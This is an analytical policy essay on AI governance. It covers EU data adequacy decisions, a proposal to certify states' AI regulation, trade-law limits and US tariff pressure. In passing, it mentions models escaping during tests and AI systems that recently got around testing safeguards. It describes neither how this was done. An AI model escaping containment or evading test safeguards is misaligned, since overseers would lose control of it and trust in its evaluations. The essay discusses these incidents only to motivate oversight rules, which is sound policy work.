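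Losing adequacy raises companies' costs but doesn't stop trade. After *Schrems I*, companies had four months to move to other legal tools, and European customers could still buy American services. The New Economics Foundation, a British think tank, and University College London estimated in 2020 that if the EU refused to grant the UK adequacy, British firms would spend a total of £1 billion to £1.6 billion on extra compliance work, mainly putting standard clauses in place. The estimate doesn't include lost sales. American companies may also have grown used to doing without adequacy. About 5,300 had joined Privacy Shield, according to Ferracane and colleagues, but Duball reports just over 3,700 participants in the current framework.

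### Politics and paperwork

Critics say the Commission's choices follow politics, and its own criteria openly include politics. In 2017 it published four factors for deciding which countries to assess: trade ties, the amount of data flowing from the EU, the country's role as a privacy model for its region, and the overall political relationship. ITIF's *Unlocking EU Global Digital Trade* (2023) complains that Britain had to prove itself as soon as it left the EU, and that very little is known about how the Commission chooses countries. ITIF, an American think tank that takes money from technology companies, overstates the second point, since the four factors are public.

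Whether it also affects the result is harder to prove. The Commission approved the United States three times, the third time against the European Parliament's advice, and the court struck down the first two approvals. Defenders of the system can say that judges corrected the mistakes and that South Korea had to reform its regulator before the Commission approved it. Klingvall describes legal challenges as part of any healthy system. But the corrections were slow. Safe Harbour lasted 15 years and Privacy Shield four, and companies that relied on them in good faith had to redo their contracts each time.

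The other common complaint is that officials compare legal texts and rarely check what companies do. Under all three American agreements, companies have certified themselves. In 2008 Chris Connolly of the Australian consultancy Galexia examined the 1,597 organisations on the Safe Harbour list and found that only 348 met the scheme's most basic requirements. The FTC brought its first case under the scheme in 2009, nine years after it began.

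Checks improved under Privacy Shield. By 2019 the Commerce Department was examining 30 randomly chosen companies a month, or about 360 a year out of roughly 5,000. The Commission's review that year found that the checks mostly covered formalities, such as whether a company's privacy policy was online and whether its contact person answered.

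## Proposals to admit AI only from approved countries

Under the EU's data adequacy rules, a foreign country's access to the European market depends on its privacy law. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a similar test for AI safety law. Two of its twelve authors worked at Microsoft.

### Certifying states instead of developers

Under the proposal, governments would create an International AI Organization. It would write minimum standards for national AI regulation and certify every state that adopted and could enforce them, but it would not certify developers. For example, an American regulator would license the developer behind the Chilean bank's loan assistant, and the new organisation would check whether the regulator was doing its job. The regulator would deal with the developer directly, so fewer foreigners would see the developer's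 trade secrets.

Trager and colleagues suggest that each certified state should issue three kinds of licence:

- **For models** trained with more than about 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Developers would have to submit their plans before training.
- **For firms** that train such models, provided they are secure and have followed earlier rules.
- **For large data centres**, which could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers.

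Unlike rules on deployers, these licences would apply before any sale, so they could cover a model that escapes during a test.

Members would enforce the system by banning imports of products whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified state, and could also refuse to sell that state specialised chips. The organisation could make these restrictions a condition of certification, so a country that kept buying from an uncertified state would risk losing its own certificate. Punishing a country that breaks an agreement normally takes political effort, which each government would rather leave to the others. This condition would make punishment the default, and governments would need political effort to avoid it. Trager and colleagues admit that such a strict agreement would be harder to launch and might unravel if a few large markets left.

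Chile could probably get a certificate easily, since it has few developers to license and could ask the organisation to monitor them on its behalf. It would mainly have to give up uncertified suppliers.

The import ban is so broad that, read literally, it would exclude a car whose engineers had used an uncertified coding assistant. Customs officers would have no way to detect this. A workable version would probably start with the models and AI services that firms buy directly.

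### Planes, ships and grey lists

The proposal borrows from aviation, shipping and banking. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each country oversees its airlines. It cannot ground a plane, but governments use its standards to decide which foreign airlines to admit. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar all of a country's airlines if the country doesn't meet those standards. In shipping, a similar body audits countries, and foreign ports can detain or turn away ships from countries that fall short.

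The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a group of governments, sets rules against money laundering. It puts countries with weak controls on a "grey list" if they have agreed to improve, and on a "black list" if they aren't cooperating. Grey-listing doesn't restrict transactions. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) explains that banks and investors may still pull back from a listed country, which gives its government a reason to change the law.

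*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) measured this effect by comparing money flows around each listing with the flows otherwise expected, and looking for a sudden drop on the date FATF published its decision. Grey-listing reduced inflows by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. A country that produces $50 billion a quarter would lose between $650 million and $1.3 billion of inflows. Only 40% to 70% of the loss came back after a country left the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have cut.

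Lagarda and Verastegui review several earlier studies that found little or no effect, and their own estimates don't show whether listing reduces money laundering. Still, their estimates suggest that an official list can cost a country a lot of money without a formal ban, and that a mistaken listing could do lasting harm.

An AI list would have much more powerful targets than grey-listing did. Grey-listing mainly hurt emerging and developing economies, which need foreign banks more than foreign banks need them. An AI list would most need to influence the United States and China, and most countries depend on those two states for AI. A country that bars one state's airlines can still receive flights from others, but a country that barred American and Chinese models would have very few left to buy.

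Trager and colleagues also cite a 2022 review of treaties as evidence that agreements with a trade component are more likely to work. The review found that treaties about trade and finance usually achieved their aims, which is weaker support for using trade penalties to enforce safety rules. But it also found that enforcement provisions were the only design choice that might improve treaties on other subjects.

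### How an AI adequacy decision could work

A smaller group of states could adapt the EU's method for personal data without creating a world organisation. Suppose Chile and ten other deployer states agree to assess foreign AI laws together. They would have to settle five things:

1. **The standard.** The group lists what a foreign law must achieve. Developers might have to test models for named dangers, isolate them during tests, report escapes within days and admit inspectors. The law must work about as well as the group's own rules, but it need not copy them. The group must also decide whether military AI counts. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that AI laws frequently exempt defence, as the EU's does.
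2. **The evidence.** Assessors read the law, then examine the regulator's budget, staff, inspections and penalties. They also retest a sample of models. FATF similarly grades countries on 11 practical outcomes as well as on their laws. Comparing legal texts alone would repeat the mistake of Safe Harbour, whose members often ignored its basic requirements.
3. **The assessors.** A technical panel publishes its findings, ministers vote, and courts can review the result. Publishing the findings first makes it easier to see when ministers approve a country for political reasons. A decision could also cover only part of a country. In 2025 California passed a law that requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. If the group thought this law strict enough, it could approve the developers that the law covers without approving the whole United States.
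4. **Purchases without a decision.** The Chilean bank could still buy from a developer that passed an independent audit and signed standard terms on testing and incidents. Like the EU's standard contractual clauses, these terms would not bind the developer's government, which could order it to withhold test results or weaken a safeguard.
5. **Withdrawal.** The group reviews each decision every two years and can suspend it after a serious incident. Banks get perhaps a year to replace their models. Open-weight models need their own rule, because firms that have downloaded one can keep running it. The group could allow those trained before the suspension.

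Withdrawing a country's approval is the hardest step. If most Chilean banks ran on American models, ministers would hesitate to suspend approval of the United States, and American officials would know it. The EU faced a similar problem with personal data, when a new American framework spared Meta from stopping its transfers. A suspension that applied only to new purchases, or only to high-risk uses such as lending, would disrupt buyers less and so would be a more credible threat.

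### Common standards and reusable test reports

Deployer states could also influence developers without judging any country's law, for instance by forming coalitions in standards bodies, as Hacker and colleagues propose. At the International Organization for Standardization, a draft passes if two thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes oppose it. If 30 of these members voted, 23 could pass a standard against the other seven, and the United States and China could not block it by themselves.

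The votes matter less than they appear to, because experts write the drafts and large companies can afford to send more of them. Developers can also ignore a standard until a law or a customer requires it. Banks can already ask for certification under ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, but that standard covers how an organisation manages AI, not whether a particular model is safe.

Christoph (2026), in *The EU’s Real AI Leverage*, proposes a quicker route. Developers of the most capable models already have to prepare safety reports under the EU's code of practice. He wants every report to include a summary in a common format, which would give:

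- the version of the model
- how much access the testers had
- how they tried to draw out dangerous behaviour
- which statistical tests they used
- which hazards they covered

A Japanese or Australian regulator could then decide whether the test was good enough without repeating it. Countries would not have to agree on how safe a model must be, and a developer could prepare one set of evidence instead of five.

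This would suit Chile's bank supervisor, which could not afford to test every model itself. But developers send their full reports to the EU's AI Office, so the supervisor would need a right to see them or a promise from the developer to share them. Christoph also points out that qualified testers are scarce and that regulators have not agreed on testing methods. Countries that want their own AI industry may prefer to build up local testers, even at a higher cost.

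A common report would put little pressure on a developer with bad results unless buyers or regulators acted on them. New York's employers could publish a poor bias audit and keep using the tool. So the deployer states would still need their own rule about which results are unacceptable.

### What trade law allows

A bank that uses a model over the internet is probably buying a service. Under the World Trade Organization's (WTO) agreement on services, a member must treat services from one member no worse than similar services from another. It must also treat foreign services no worse than its own, but only in sectors where it has promised to do so. A ban on AI from uncertified countries appears to break the first rule, because it could treat two equally safe models differently depending on where their developers trained them.

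The agreement lets a country recognise another's standards or licences, provided it gives other members an adequate chance to show that theirs deserve the same treatment. AI adequacy decisions would fit this provision reasonably well if any government could apply for one.

Otherwise, the state would need an exception, such as those for public morals, public order, health and safety. WTO judges ask how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it, how far it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive one was reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think import and export controls on AI are compatible with trade law in principle, but two older disputes suggest how a carelessly designed control could fail.

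In 2005, WTO judges accepted that the United States could restrict online gambling to protect public morals. But the United States lost part of the case because it had not shown that the ban also applied to American companies taking bets on horse races. A state that requires safety tests of foreign developers should therefore require the same tests of its own developers.

In the other dispute, the United States had barred shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998 the judges objected, partly because the ban excluded shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if the boat came from an uncertified country, and because the United States expected other governments to adopt essentially the same programme as its own. The United States then agreed to accept programmes of comparable effectiveness, and in 2001 the judges upheld the revised system. An AI scheme would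 be legally safer if it accepted different kinds of regulation and gave careful developers in unapproved countries a separate way to gain admission.

The national security exception is broader, but a WTO panel ruled in 2019 that governments do not have complete discretion to invoke it. A government would find it hard to argue that a biased AI loan assistant is a security emergency.

The WTO's agreement on technical barriers covers goods, so it would apply to a medical scanner that contains AI but not to an online chatbot. It requires governments to base their rules on international standards where suitable ones exist, and presumes that rules following those standards do not obstruct trade unnecessarily. A coalition that wins a vote in a standards body therefore gains a legal defence for rules that follow the standard. Requiring common test reports should cause the least trouble under trade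 law, because regulators would ask every developer for the same information.

Some trade treaties also forbid governments from demanding a foreign company's source code as a condition of sale. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada protects algorithms too, but lets regulators and courts demand access for a specific investigation. It is less clear whether such clauses protect a model's parameters. Regulators can mostly avoid these restrictions by asking for test results and incident reports instead.

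WTO cases take years. The organisation has had no working appeals body since 2019, so a losing government can often appeal and leave the case unresolved. For a small country, an American tariff is a more immediate danger than a WTO case.

### American pressure on digital rules

In February 2025 President Trump ordered officials to consider tariffs against countries whose digital taxes, fines or regulations burdened American companies. Canada dropped its digital services tax that June, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. In August the EU and the United States promised in a joint statement to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". In December the US Trade Representative threatened restrictions on European service companies and named several possible targets, including the software company SAP and the AI developer Mistral.

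The pressure continued in June 2026, when Trump threatened a 100% tariff on goods from EU countries that planned new digital services taxes, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*. In July American lawmakers urged him to investigate the EU's laws on digital markets and online platforms, according to Stanciuc (2026), *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*. Within days he announced an investigation and complained that fines on technology companies were unfair, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*. The investigation falls under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the government respond to unfair foreign practices with tariffs. In November the government's trade office made findings against 14 economies under the same law, but these concern excess manufacturing capacity (USTR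 2026).

These threats mostly concerned taxes, competition and online platforms. A refusal to certify the United States could provoke a stronger reaction because it would shut out every American developer without a separate approval and publicly declare American law inadequate, whereas an EU fine punishes one company for its own conduct.

Pressure from Washington may already have affected the AI Act. According to *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025), this pressure and similar demands from European companies and politicians led the Commission to consider a pause. Missing technical standards also contributed to the delay that followed, so nobody can say how much of it was due to Washington.

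### Who might join a coalition

A coalition could share the burden of retaliation, and many governments say they want stronger control of AI. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Their statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), mentions AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards.

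In November France hosted a meeting that produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Its signers promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models, supported by shared technical standards. The framework could help make test reports reusable, but the declaration sets no common limits on risk. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the only countries to sign were France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. The United States, China, Britain, Germany, India and Japan did not sign. Ten companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but Google and Meta did not.

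The six countries could recognise one another's test reports fairly easily. They could achieve much less with an import ban, because most leading developers are based in states that did not sign.

### When developers stay away

A developer may also respond to a costly rule by keeping its product out of the market. Suppose a Chilean rule would cost a developer 10 million euros a year, and its Chilean customers bring in 4 million in profit. The developer will leave unless the same rule is adopted by other countries that together bring in at least 6 million in profit.

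The EU is worth far more than that, but developers have still delayed or withheld products there:

| Product | What the developer did | Rule or regulator involved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT** (OpenAI) | Blocked users in Italy in March 2023 | Order from the Italian privacy regulator | Returned after four weeks with new privacy options and age checks |
| **Bard** (Google) | Left the EU out when it opened the chatbot to 180 countries in May 2023 | Questions from the Irish privacy regulator | Launched two months later |
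| **Meta AI** (Meta) | Postponed its European launch in June 2024 | Irish regulator's objections to training on users' posts | Launched in March 2025 with fewer features |
| **Apple Intelligence** (Apple) | Left EU iPhones out of the October 2024 launch | EU competition rules for digital markets | Launched about five months later |
| **Llama 3.2 image models and Llama 4** (Meta) | Wrote licences that gave no rights to people and companies based in the EU | Meta blamed unpredictable European regulation | Europeans could use other firms' products but not build on the models |

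Most of these cases involved privacy or competition law, not AI safety, and the companies may have had other motives, since a public delay puts pressure on regulators. Apart from the Llama models, the products arrived within a year, which suggests that the EU was too valuable to abandon, but Chile could not count on the same treatment.

Meta's licences hurt European vendors more than European customers. A Portuguese vendor could not lawfully build a loan assistant on Llama 4, but the Lisbon bank could buy one built on Llama 4 from an American vendor. The Chinese company Tencent has also published models under licences that exclude the EU, Britain and South Korea.

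Other developers accepted EU safety commitments. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The signers generally each publish one safety framework that applies worldwide, which is consistent with a de facto Brussels effect. But Anthropic and OpenAI had published their first frameworks in 2023, before the EU adopted the AI Act, so the Act did not start the practice, though it may have made the frameworks harder to abandon.

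### Is there a Brussels effect for AI?

Crum doubts that the AI Act will repeat the success of EU privacy law, although he wrote too early to measure the Act's effects. He argues that the risks of AI are less well understood than those of earlier digital technologies and that the Act mostly prescribes procedures, leaving much of their content open. He therefore expects governments to learn from one another and copy selectively, with the EU as one influence among several.

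The laws other countries have adopted mostly fit his forecast. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, sets special duties for "high-impact" systems and requires large foreign companies to appoint a local representative. Both features resemble the AI Act, but the maximum fine is only 30 million won, or about $20,000. In the EU, the maximum for a deployer is at least 15 million euros, unless it is a small firm. Vietnam passed a law with risk categories in December 2025, and Chile's government proposed a similar bill in 2024. Japan chose a law without penalties. Canada's bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, and Colorado replaced its risk-based act before it took effect.

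This is a weakened de jure effect, since legislators have borrowed the EU's categories more readily than its penalties, and some have since changed their minds. The similarities don't prove that the EU caused these laws, because governments were responding to the same products and drawing on the same OECD principles. The EU has also postponed its high-risk rules, which has given other countries less to copy and no results to learn from.

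There is even less evidence of a de facto effect on safety. Developers can easily give Europeans different privacy settings or switch off a feature in Europe, as several have done, but training a leading model twice would be much harder. EU rules on training and testing are therefore more likely to change products worldwide than rules on notices or human review. If the Commission made a developer isolate its experiments properly, for example, the developer would have little reason to run less secure ones for other markets.
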